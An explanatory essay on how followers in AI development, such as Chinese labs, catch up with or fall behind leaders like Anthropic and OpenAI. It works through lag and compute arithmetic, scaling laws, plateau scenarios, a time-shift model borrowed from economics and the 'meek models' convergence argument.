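# How Followers in AI Catch Up When the Leader's Progress Slows

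## What it means to be behind, and the ways a leader can slow down

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and a larger number build models that come close. In 2026 the companies at the front are American, led by Anthropic and OpenAI. The strongest companies behind them are Chinese, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The leader is the developer or country with the most capable AI at a given date, a follower is one that trails it, and the frontier is the highest capability anyone has reached. Whether the gap between leader and follower grows or shrinks depends partly on whether the leader speeds up, holds its pace, slows down or stops, and also on whether the follower's pace changes at the same time.

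People usually state a follower's distance from the leader in months, but the number depends on where the count starts and ends. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), placed it level with American models from about five months earlier. But Anthropic had already launched a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7. The blogger's trendlines project that Chinese models will reach that level in March 2027, which is 11 months after Anthropic did and a little under eight months after Kimi K3's announcement. So China could be described as five, eight or 11 months behind.

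### Gap, lag and catch-up time

There are three ways to measure how far a follower is behind the leader. The capability gap is the difference in ability between leader and follower on the same date. The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level.

On a graph with dates along the bottom and capability up the side, each developer has a rising curve. The gap is the vertical distance between the curves. The lag is the horizontal distance from the follower's present position back to the leader's curve, and the catch-up time is the horizontal distance from the leader's present position forward to the follower's curve. The lag can be measured from past progress, but the catch-up time is a forecast that depends on assumptions about the follower's future computing power, staff and methods.

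Even with past data, the measured lag depends on the rule used to define it. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses results from many benchmarks to place models on a single scale of capability. The index assigns each model one ability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, using the values that best reproduce the observed results. For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average, and the average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than the older frontier model's, the same data give a lag of six months.

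The size of the gap also depends on how capability is measured. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing developers by pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. But this measure covers only the first stage of training. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Comparing two developers with such models by loss alone would miss the large gap in their capability scores.

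### Compute, algorithms and scaling laws

Compute is the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Followers usually have much less compute than the leader. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

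Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. The term usually covers better training data as well as better algorithms. Its speed is hard to estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates under which the compute needed for a fixed result halves every six to eight months, or falls three- to fourfold a year. A wider survey by Epoch AI found estimates with error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The survey's own best guess, which includes later-stage training, was tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Public data are thin because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used to train a model.

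Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer with 100 units of compute and methods three times as efficient as last year's has 300 units of effective compute, measured in last year's terms. This is a simplification because it treats efficiency as one number that applies to every developer. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older network design to the transformer, which today's language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 on small training runs and by a factor of 26 on runs thirty times larger. When gains grow with scale like this, a leader with more compute benefits more from the same idea than a follower does.

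A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied one for time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes half the time. Their relationship is a power law:

log Y = α + γ (log A + log C)

Here Y is the time horizon, A the efficiency of the algorithms and C the training compute, while α and γ are constants. Every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, whether the increase comes from more chips or from better methods. The paper tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the training method stays nearly the same while compute varies. A single slope for all the models and tests accounted for about 91 percent of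 the variation left after allowing for differences in starting level. The paper does not treat the result as decisive, because the fit flattened somewhat at the top and the test covered only two families.

If something like this law holds, the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's matters more than the difference. A follower with 1 unit of effective compute when the leader has 10 is in the same relative position as one with 100 when the leader has 1,000.

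### Turning a ratio into months

Suppose the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and both multiply theirs by a factor G every year. Going back one year divides the leader's figure by G, and going back s years divides it by G to the power s. The leader was at the follower's present level when that divisor equalled R. Solving for s gives

lag = ln R / ln G years

With a ratio of 10 and fourfold growth a year, the lag is 2.30 / 1.39, or 1.66 years, about 20 months. Fourfold is a round number chosen for simple arithmetic, and effective compute has probably grown faster. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and the same ratio of 10 is a lag of only 10 months. A large gap in effective compute can therefore mean a short lag when growth is fast.

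Lag and catch-up time are equal while both sides grow at the same steady rate. They differ once either side changes speed, because the lag depends on how fast the leader grew and the catch-up time depends on how fast the follower will grow. The table starts from the 20-month lag and changes the growth rates from that point on.

| Case | Leader's growth a year | Follower's growth a year | Ratio after two years | Lag after two years | Later course |
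|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Leader speeds up | 10× | 4× | about 62 | about 22 months | Lag grows by about 5 months a year |
| (b) Nothing changes | 4× | 4× | 10 | 20 months | Lag stays at 20 months |
| (c) Only the leader slows | 2× | 4× | 2.5 | 16 months | Follower draws level after 3.3 years |
| (d) Leader stops | none | 4× | follower ahead | none | Follower had drawn level after 1.7 years |
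| (e) Both slow | 2× | 2× | 10 | 32 months | Lag levels off at 3.3 years |

A slowdown confined to the leader closes the gap, but one that both share leaves the ratio between them the same and lengthens the follower's lag, because each step takes everyone longer. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that a technique that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold difference in compute unchanged.

The lag is also slow to reflect a change in pace. When only the leader slows, the ratio begins to fall at once, but the lag stays at 20 months for the next 20 months because the follower is still passing through levels that the leader crossed at its old speed. If the leader stops, the lag stays at 20 months until the follower catches up, then drops to zero. The lag also understates the effect of the acceleration in case (a). After two years it has risen by only two months, but the follower's catch-up time, at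 its own fourfold pace, has gone from 20 months to 36.

All five cases assume that the follower's growth rate doesn't depend on what the leader does. That is doubtful, because followers learn from leaders through papers, staff, products and imitation. This spread of knowledge, called diffusion, leaves a follower with less to learn as it gets closer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion. That follower takes 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that halts. Gan took the 12 months from a published scenario as an assumption and derived the 81 percent by fitting the model to it, so neither number is a measurement. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. To the extent that a follower copies the leader, case (d) underestimates how long catching up takes.

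### Four causes of a plateau

A plateau is a period in which the leader's capability rises much more slowly than before, or not at all. There is no plateau at present. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code that the models had not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) read the same data as evidence against a plateau in pretraining. The data cover only one company and one kind of text. A plateau could happen in four ways, which affect followers differently.

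A leader can slow down because its method is nearing a ceiling, where more effective compute adds little. A follower below the ceiling can keep improving until it reaches the ceiling too, so the gap in ability shrinks even if the leader keeps ten times the effective compute. The arithmetic in the table does not cover this case, because it assumes that more effective compute keeps producing more capability. However, an apparent ceiling may come from the test. On a test scored from 0 to 100, the best models end up close together near the top whether or not their abilities have converged. A developer may also keep improving by using a different method. Lorica notes that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, with pretraining loss roughly unchanged.

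The leader's inputs could also grow more slowly. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A company can outgrow the world total only for so long. Anthropic and OpenAI probably used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they had 20 percent and kept quadrupling while the world total tripled, they would use about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than chip production. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A follower with a small share of the world's chips could grow for longer before reaching the same limit, which would make this case (c). But if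 chips became scarce for everyone, or export controls kept the follower from buying them, the result would be closer to case (e), or worse for the follower.

Ideas may become harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

A is again the efficiency of the algorithms, E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Because β is positive, the same experiments produce a smaller percentage improvement as algorithms get better. Steady progress requires ever more experiments, and in the long run the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E. A cut in compute growth therefore slows progress both by making training runs smaller and by slowing research. If compute for research and training grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections as of 2025, Whitfill and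 colleagues found that AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

That forecast assumes that compute, rather than research labour, limits the search for ideas, so it rules out AI researchers speeding up progress by themselves. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began falling seven times faster, with no comparably abrupt change visible in its spending on compute, which Epoch AI reported in November was growing about threefold a year. This casts some doubt on the assumption. When ideas get harder to find, the effects on a follower are mixed. Its algorithms are less advanced, so each experiment should bring a larger percentage improvement, but it has less compute, so it can run fewer experiments.

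Finally, the leader may halt on purpose. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario where they don't, superintelligence arrives in 2030. Pachocki has proposed that each company adopt "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until the company's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. A leader that halts alone is in case (d).

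When both sides pause, the capability gap stays fixed because neither advances. The lag grows by a month every month, because it is measured from the date the leader passed the follower's current level. The catch-up time falls if both keep installing chips, because the follower would have more compute when it resumed work. In Gan's model, the catch-up time drops from 12 months at the start of a shared pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Over those two years, a six-month lag grows to 30 months.

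Forecasters hold three main views about which of these patterns to expect. Some expect followers to stay a roughly fixed time behind, because they move along the same path at about the same speed, as in case (b). Others expect followers to converge on the leader, because returns diminish and the leader reaches the harder part first. A third group expects the leader to pull away, because the best AI speeds up AI research and the leader has both the best AI and the most compute to run it on.

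## The view that followers stay a fixed time behind

The simplest forecast for a follower is that it will reach the leader's current capability in D months, where the lag D is constant. The follower's capability at time t then equals the leader's at time t − D, so its capability curve has the same shape as the leader's, shifted D months to the right. This time-shift model doesn't require the leader to progress steadily. If the leader speeds up, the follower speeds up D months later, and if the leader levels off, the follower levels off at the same capability D months later.

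*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the grantmaking organisation Coefficient Giving, applies this model to poor countries in a world where AI greatly accelerates growth in rich ones. Its numbers don't apply to companies that develop AI, because it covers economies that adopt AI and counts China among the leaders. Its explanation of what could cause a fixed lag also applies to those companies, with some changes.

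### How a cost disadvantage becomes a delay

In the essay's model, an economy consists of many tasks, such as driving trucks and filing taxes, that people or machines can do. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. As machines improve, the cost of automating each task falls, so firms automate harder and harder tasks.

A poor country goes through the same sequence later. Machines cost more to run there because loans are expensive, power is unreliable and engineers are scarce. The workers that machines would replace also earn less. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year, even if it is used in a poor country. In Seattle it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, and the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, Malawi, it replaces a worker who costs $2,000, and the employer loses $48,000. That employer has to wait until robots are much cheaper.

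Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, the essay's technical note, derives the length of the wait:

D = h log₂ R

Here h is the number of years machine costs take to halve, and R is how many times higher the ratio of machine cost to labour cost is in the poorer country. Each halving cancels a factor of two in this disadvantage. A tenfold disadvantage takes about 3.3 halvings to cancel, so if costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years. The formula does not include the difficulty of the task, so easy and hard tasks all arrive ten years late, and the whole curve shifts without changing shape.

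Latham-Proença's central estimate of the lag is also ten years, based mainly on how slowly earlier technologies spread. Latham-Proença could not estimate the cost disadvantage directly and inferred the tenfold figure from the ten-year lag, so the example illustrates the formula but is not evidence for it.

### From economies to AI developers

For a developer, the relevant cost is the cost of training a model to a given level of capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes several investors with different budgets, none of whom can yet afford to train a model with a particular capability. As training becomes more efficient, the largest investor reaches that capability first and a middle-sized one follows, but by then the largest can train a much better model. The same improvement in efficiency lets the follower reach the capability, which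 the paper calls the access effect, and raises the performance that any given budget can buy, which it calls the performance effect.

The lag formula still applies if R is the ratio of the leader's budget to the follower's and h is the time in which the cost of a given capability halves. With a tenth of the leader's budget and costs that halve every eight months, a follower is about 27 months behind. If budgets are also growing, the lag is shorter because the follower's spending rises while the cost falls. In that case h is the doubling time of effective compute, and the formula equals ln R / ln G. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, which implies that effective compute grows three- to tenfold a year.

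Two parts of the economic model fit AI developers less well. A firm in Malawi buys robots that other people have improved, and the price of those robots falls whatever the firm does. An AI developer has to discover better methods or learn them from someone else, so costs fall equally fast for leader and follower only if knowledge spreads freely. The disadvantage R is also less stable for developers. For a country it reflects wages, power grids and skills, which change over decades, while for a developer it depends on investment and export controls, which can change within a year.

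### A fixed time and a growing distance

Coefficient Giving compares the two economies to cyclists thirty seconds apart. On a flat road the distance between them stays constant. When the leader reaches a downhill stretch and speeds up, the distance grows, although the second rider still passes every point thirty seconds after the first. A thirty-second gap is 300 metres at 10 metres a second and 600 metres at 20 metres a second.

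In the essay's central scenario, automation takes 15 years and raises growth in the leading economies from 2 to 18 percent a year. The 18 percent comes from another model of a fully automated economy. Poor countries get the same boost ten years later. By year 25, their incomes are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. The final ratio of income without the delay to income with it is e^(0.16 × 10), or about 5, where 0.16 is the full boost to annual growth and 10 is the lag in years.

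If the leading rider instead stops at the bottom of the hill, the second rider is still descending at full speed and arrives thirty seconds later. The table shows a follower one year behind a leader whose score doubles every year until year 3 and then stays the same.

| Year | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
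| 4 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The gap is widest when the leader stops and is gone a year later. In the time-shift model, the catch-up time always equals the lag, however large the gap has become. This claim is stronger than the growth-rate arithmetic supports, because in that arithmetic the follower takes longer to catch up if only the leader speeds up. The time-shift model assumes that the follower also goes through the leader's acceleration.

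The essay calls its version of this case "the fade". AI boosts growth for a while, then the boost dies away in the leading economies while poor countries are still receiving theirs, so the gap the delay created disappears. In a different scenario, "the plateau", growth rates stop rising but stay high everywhere, and the fivefold income gap remains.

Whether the follower catches up on time depends on why the leader levelled off. In the automation model, leading economies level off because they run out of tasks to automate. Machine costs keep falling, so the poorer country's remaining tasks gradually become worth automating. If machine costs stopped falling, both economies would stall and the gap would be permanent. Similarly, an AI developer can reach the leader's ceiling if capability keeps getting cheaper, but not if the leader stalled because training stopped getting cheaper and budgets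 stopped growing for everyone.

### Why the US–China gap might hold

The AI Futures Project forecast a roughly constant gap between the United States and China in *Why America Wins*, a blog post from spring 2025. The post answered readers who thought the group's scenario *AI 2027* underestimated China. In that scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028. It steals American methods and finished models but never fully closes the gap.

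The argument for this view is based on each country's share of AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, and it expected those shares to hold through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025, and export controls made their compute about 60 percent more expensive. These figures imply that China was adding about a sixth as much compute as the United States, close to the fifth it already had, so the ratio R would change little.

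If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a ratio of five would normally mean a lag of 14 months rather than three to six. The post attributes the difference to how each country divides its compute. From 2026, China in the scenario puts 10 percent of the world's AI compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The company therefore has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the national project, which at the same growth rate means a lag of three and a half to six months.

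The post argues that methods and talent would do little to change this. Methods leak so readily, according to the post, that all the big companies in both countries were within about a year of each other. Researchers need compute to test ideas. In the group's own model, multiplying the pool of top research talent by 1,000 sped up progress only 25-fold, so a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would hardly matter.

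For China, a steady lag may be a deliberate aim. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China smuggles chips and copies methods to hold the gap at one to two years instead of four or five. Meanwhile, it builds its own chip industry and uses AI in factories and weapons. Alexander drew this account mostly from personal conversations, and he also writes for the AI Futures Project's blog, so it is weak independent support.

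*Why America Wins* made a forecast covering about three years. It predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, in 2027 or 2028, before China could make enough advanced chips of its own. The post acknowledged that China would be in a strong position if this happened in the 2030s instead. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) later moved its median for the full automation of coding three to five years later than in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo (2026), who leads the group, then moved his own median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's new date falls inside the post's window, while Lifland's is still outside it. Both forecasts are from April 2026, before OpenAI published evidence that its pretraining had sped up sharply.

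The chip estimates are also dated. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the compute gap appears to be widening, which would lengthen the lag. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open-weight models in early 2026 is within the scenario's range, but scaling01's projection that Chinese developers will match Claude Mythos Preview 11 months late is well outside it. In *Why America Wins*, the forecast gap depended on how strongly chip controls were enforced. The paper projected that a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink almost to nothing by 2030 if enforcement was weak, and that a large lead would last until 2035 or beyond if it was strong.

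### Whether a lag in months survives acceleration

Suppose AI does so much of the research that a month brings as much progress as a year does now. A follower six months behind would then need to make six years of progress at today's pace to reach the leader's current level, and it is not obvious why it could do that in six months with weaker AI. The time-shift model gives one possible reason. If a developer's speed depends only on how capable its own AI is, the follower reaches each level six months after the leader and moves on from it as fast as the leader did. In symbols, dx/dt = v(x), where x is capability and v(x) is the speed of progress at that level, and any two developers that follow this equation trace the same curve at different times.

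But some kinds of acceleration, such as cheaper chips and newly published methods, reach both developers on the same date. If the leader has 10 times the follower's compute and both grow their compute fourfold a year, the follower lags by 20 months. If growth rises to sixteenfold for both at once, the ratio stays at 10 and the lag eventually falls to 10 months. If each developer moves to sixteenfold growth only when its own AI reaches a certain level, the lag stays at 20 months and the ratio rises to 100. The lag therefore stays fixed in months only if the acceleration comes from each developer's own AI and the follower's AI is as useful at each level as the leader's was.

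In Coefficient Giving's model, any acceleration is shared, because machine costs fall at the same rate for everybody. If that rate triples, the lag and the transition to automation both shrink to a third of their length. A 15-year transition with a ten-year lag would become a five-year transition with a lag of a little over three years, and the final income gap would be 1.7-fold instead of fivefold. Latham-Proença therefore describes the combination of a fast takeoff and a long lag as "internally strained". In this model the lag is a fixed fraction of the transition, so it stays constant in years only while costs fall at a steady rate.

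AI could also shorten the lag by making it easier to copy the leader. A follower could use AI to steal code, training data and finished models, or to work out a rival's methods from its products. If attack improves faster than defence, the lag would shrink as AI got better. Anthropic says Chinese developers are close behind partly because of gaps in export controls and partly because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It estimates that closing off both could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with these developers and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the lag depends partly on policy.

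Theft has limits, though. A stolen model closes the gap on the day it arrives, but the follower still needs chips to run it and to train the next one. The leader can also use its more advanced AI for defence. The AI Futures Project expected both countries to tighten security but doubted that leaks would stop by 2028, because strict isolation would drive researchers away. Coefficient Giving considers a milder form of the objection, in which AI helps poor countries adopt technology by standing in for missing experts, such as chemical engineers in Nigeria. It calls this a reason for hope but, without estimating either effect, judges it too weak to overcome the cost barriers.

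### Followers that never complete the curve

Commenting on a draft of Coefficient Giving's essay, Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, objected that many followers in history never followed the leader's whole curve. The essay itself opens with such a case, in which Britain's income per person rose from about five times Mali's in 1800 to about 25 times today. Much of the world still hasn't fully adopted electricity or computing, generations after they arrived. According to Andersen, the barriers that the essay treats as a fixed delay often left adoption permanently incomplete. The few countries that did reach the frontier began with low-wage exports and reinvested the earnings, and AI could close that route by automating the low-wage work.

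Coefficient Giving largely accepts this. It calls the assumption that Mali will eventually reach the American level of automation "probably too optimistic", and says the model could give poor countries a lower ceiling or slower growth afterwards. It left these out for simplicity and says they would strengthen its main point that faster catch-up would bring enormous benefits. With this reply, Coefficient Giving keeps the essay's conclusion but gives up the fixed lag because, as Latham-Proença notes, no value of D can reproduce a follower that stops short of the leader's level.

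A developer could stop short in the same way. Models have so far become cheaper to reproduce, but a follower that could not buy enough chips to match the leader would stay below it even after the leader had levelled off, and its lag would grow by a month every month.

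## The view that followers converge as returns diminish

A follower that never matches the leader's compute may still build a model that is nearly as good, if extra compute improves the leader's models less and less. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) analyzes this idea mathematically. It compares the best AI model of each year with a "meek" one, whose developer spends the same small sum every year. In this analysis, the two end up performing nearly equally well, even though the leader's spending grows exponentially.

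### How the leader's advantage peaks

The argument starts from a scaling law for pretraining loss:

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the loss and C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. The other term is the removable loss, and halving it takes about 88 times as much compute. OpenAI staff quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* treated each whole-number GPT as a 100-fold increase in compute, so under this law each generation would remove roughly half of the remaining removable loss.

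In the paper, chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The leader also spends 3.57 times as much each year, a figure that comes from dividing the fivefold yearly growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022 by the 1.4 for cheaper chips. The meek developer gets the improvements in chips and algorithms without spending more, so its effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year, while the leader's grows about 14-fold.

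Both start with $1,000, which in the paper buys 10²⁰ FLOP and leaves a removable loss of 0.85. After t years, the gap between them is

gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap is zero at the start and grows while the leader's loss falls faster. Later the leader has little removable loss left, the follower still has plenty, and the follower's loss falls faster. Setting the derivative to zero gives the moment when the advantage peaks:

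t = ln[ ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a) ] / (α ln g_i)

Here g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and the leader's spending, and α is the exponent 0.155. The logarithms of 14 and 3.92 are 2.64 and 1.37. Their ratio is 1.93, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.658. Dividing 0.658 by 0.155 × 1.27, or 0.197, gives 3.3 years.

The starting budget doesn't appear in this formula. It only sets the date from which the years are counted, when that budget was enough to train the best model. Gundlach and colleagues put this date at 2017 for $1,000 and 2019 for the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost. The exponent matters much more. An older scaling law's exponent of 0.057 moves the peak to about nine years (the paper says about ten).

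### Closer in loss, further behind in time

The same assumptions imply that the meek developer's lag behind the leader grows by nearly half a year every year. After t years, the meek developer has the effective compute that the leader had after 0.52t years, so its lag is 0.48t years.

| Years since the start | Leader's effective compute, relative to the follower's | Gap in loss | Lag | Catch-up time |
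|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6× | 0.12 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 3.3 | about 70× | 0.20 | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 | about 580× | 0.18 | 2.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 10 | about 340,000× | 0.09 | 4.8 years | 9.3 years |

By year ten the follower's loss is closer to the leader's than it was after one year, but the follower is almost five years behind. In this model, followers converge in loss while falling further behind in time. Which measure matters depends on whether the last small reduction in loss is worth anything.

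Few serious competitors have a fixed budget. If a company has a tenth of the leader's compute and its spending grows as fast as the leader's, the lag formula puts it about ten and a half months behind indefinitely. Its removable loss also stays 43 percent above the leader's, but both losses are shrinking, so the gap between them shrinks toward zero, halving about every 20 months, even though the time lag stays the same.

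Gundlach and colleagues also tried cases in which growth in the leader's spending slows or stops after five years. The loss gap hardly changed, because the leader's spending was already buying so little improvement. If spending stops growing, the gap in year ten is about 0.06 instead of 0.09. The lag keeps growing until shortly before year ten, then settles at 4.7 years. After that, both developers improve at the same rate through cheaper chips and better algorithms, as they do when both slow down together.

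In the paper, people who only want to run a model, not train one, catch up much sooner. The paper assumes that the size of model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year. A model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute to train, so these users gain quickly and can eventually run the best model there is. But access to a finished model doesn't make anyone better at building the next one.

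On this view, the shape of the curve matters for policy. While the leader's advantage is large, only a few organisations have the most capable models, which gives regulators and safety researchers a "governance window". Once it closes, restricting compute may not be enough to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

### From loss to test scores

Nobody buys a model for its loss, so Gundlach and colleagues translated loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

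score = A / (1 + e^(−k(L − x₀))) + b

A, k, x₀ and b are constants chosen to fit the data. Scores barely move while the loss is high, rise quickly over a middle range and then level off. The leader's advantage in score, like its advantage in loss, starts small, becomes large and then shrinks.

For a task of p steps that must all go right, the paper raises the score to the power p. The leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps. It also peaks lower, partly because no model in the data scored above 80 percent, which limits the fitted curve to at most a 33 percent chance of getting five steps right in a row.

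A leader with a more accurate model has a large advantage on long tasks. Suppose the leader gets 99 percent of steps right and the follower 95 percent. On a task of 50 steps, the leader succeeds 61 percent of the time and the follower 8 percent. If they improve to 99.9 and 99.5 percent, the success rates are 95 and 78 percent. The gap narrows, but by then people may want the models to do tasks of 500 steps, where it would be about as wide as before.

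The paper also measures similarity by how much human text an ideal observer would need to decide which model predicts it better. This amount is inversely proportional to the loss gap, so it grows as the models converge. With a 5 percent error rate, the observer would need about 13 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) at the peak of the leader's advantage and about 30 in year ten. That is still only a sentence or two, though a human observer would need far more.

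The paper's comparison with real models gave mixed results. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly converged on the best models at any price. This fits the theory's account of running models, although scores on a test with a maximum tend to converge anyway. For training, the authors had no compute figures, so they used model size as a rough substitute, which limited them to open-weight models. By that measure the gap looked constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. The theory predicts that the gap for models with seven billion parameters will peak around 2027, which is consistent with a gap that hadn't begun to shrink in 2025. But the largest gap in the scores came in 2023 and 2024, which the theory did not predict.

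### When a small difference in loss matters

The weakest part of the argument is the inference that models with similar loss are similarly useful, and Gundlach and colleagues give some of the reasons themselves. Very little human text involves elementary arithmetic, so a model that learns the rules of arithmetic gains a whole skill but lowers its average loss only slightly. In a contest, a model with a slight edge can win most rounds. The paper cites research on board games suggesting that a player with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling away from its opponent, although the advantage may fade as both approach perfect play.

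OpenAI's loss figures suggest that small differences in loss can matter a great deal. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on the company's private code, and a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 0.15 lower, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In the meek-models calculation, the gap peaks at 0.20 and is still 0.09 in year ten. The comparison is rough, because the losses are measured on different text and OpenAI's newer models also had much more reinforcement learning. Still, a gap of about 0.1 could plausibly separate a model that solves open problems from one that doesn't.

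Reinforcement learning is a more basic problem for the theory. The floor of 1.7 exists because a model can learn only so much from predicting a fixed body of human text. A model that attempts problems and learns from the results can acquire skills that aren't in the text, so this floor does not limit it. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their conclusions hold in that case.

A follower could reach a lower loss than the leader and still have the weaker model. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against about 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's version of the capability index (137 against 149), according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

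### Whether returns are in fact diminishing

Under the loss law, every further improvement takes a larger multiple of compute. That doesn't have to slow progress over time, because compute and algorithms have been improving exponentially. Progress has sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. A straight line fits the 13 record-setting models from o1-mini, at 137 points, to Claude Fable 5, at 162.

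Epoch AI's data go up to September 1, 2026, and no model had set a record since June 9. That 12-week gap is not unusual, since the next record after o1 took 15 weeks.

Epoch AI's April 2026 report *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration on three of four measures. The fourth, an index built from the coding test WeirdML V2, showed progress at a steady pace. Models get only five attempts at that test and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions.

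In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist broke the index down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company appears to have sped up once, with steady progress before and after. The blogger suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both increases and reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI. If so, the change is a one-time increase in speed that reaches companies at different times, which looks more like a fixed lag than convergence.

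The forecast also depends on the choice of scale. The capability index has no ceiling corresponding to the floor of 1.7 on loss. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute always stays the same number of points behind. A meek developer would gain about 7 points a year while the leader gained 14, so the gap would widen without limit. The power law for time horizon also has no ceiling. Convergence in the meek-models sense therefore requires usefulness to level off along with loss, and these measures show little sign of that so far.

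*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 153 on the capability index, so a follower that had matched OpenAI's loss in 2023 and then relied on pretraining alone would have fallen far behind. In 2026 the fall in loss sped up sevenfold, whereas the loss law predicts a smaller fall each year when effective compute grows steadily.

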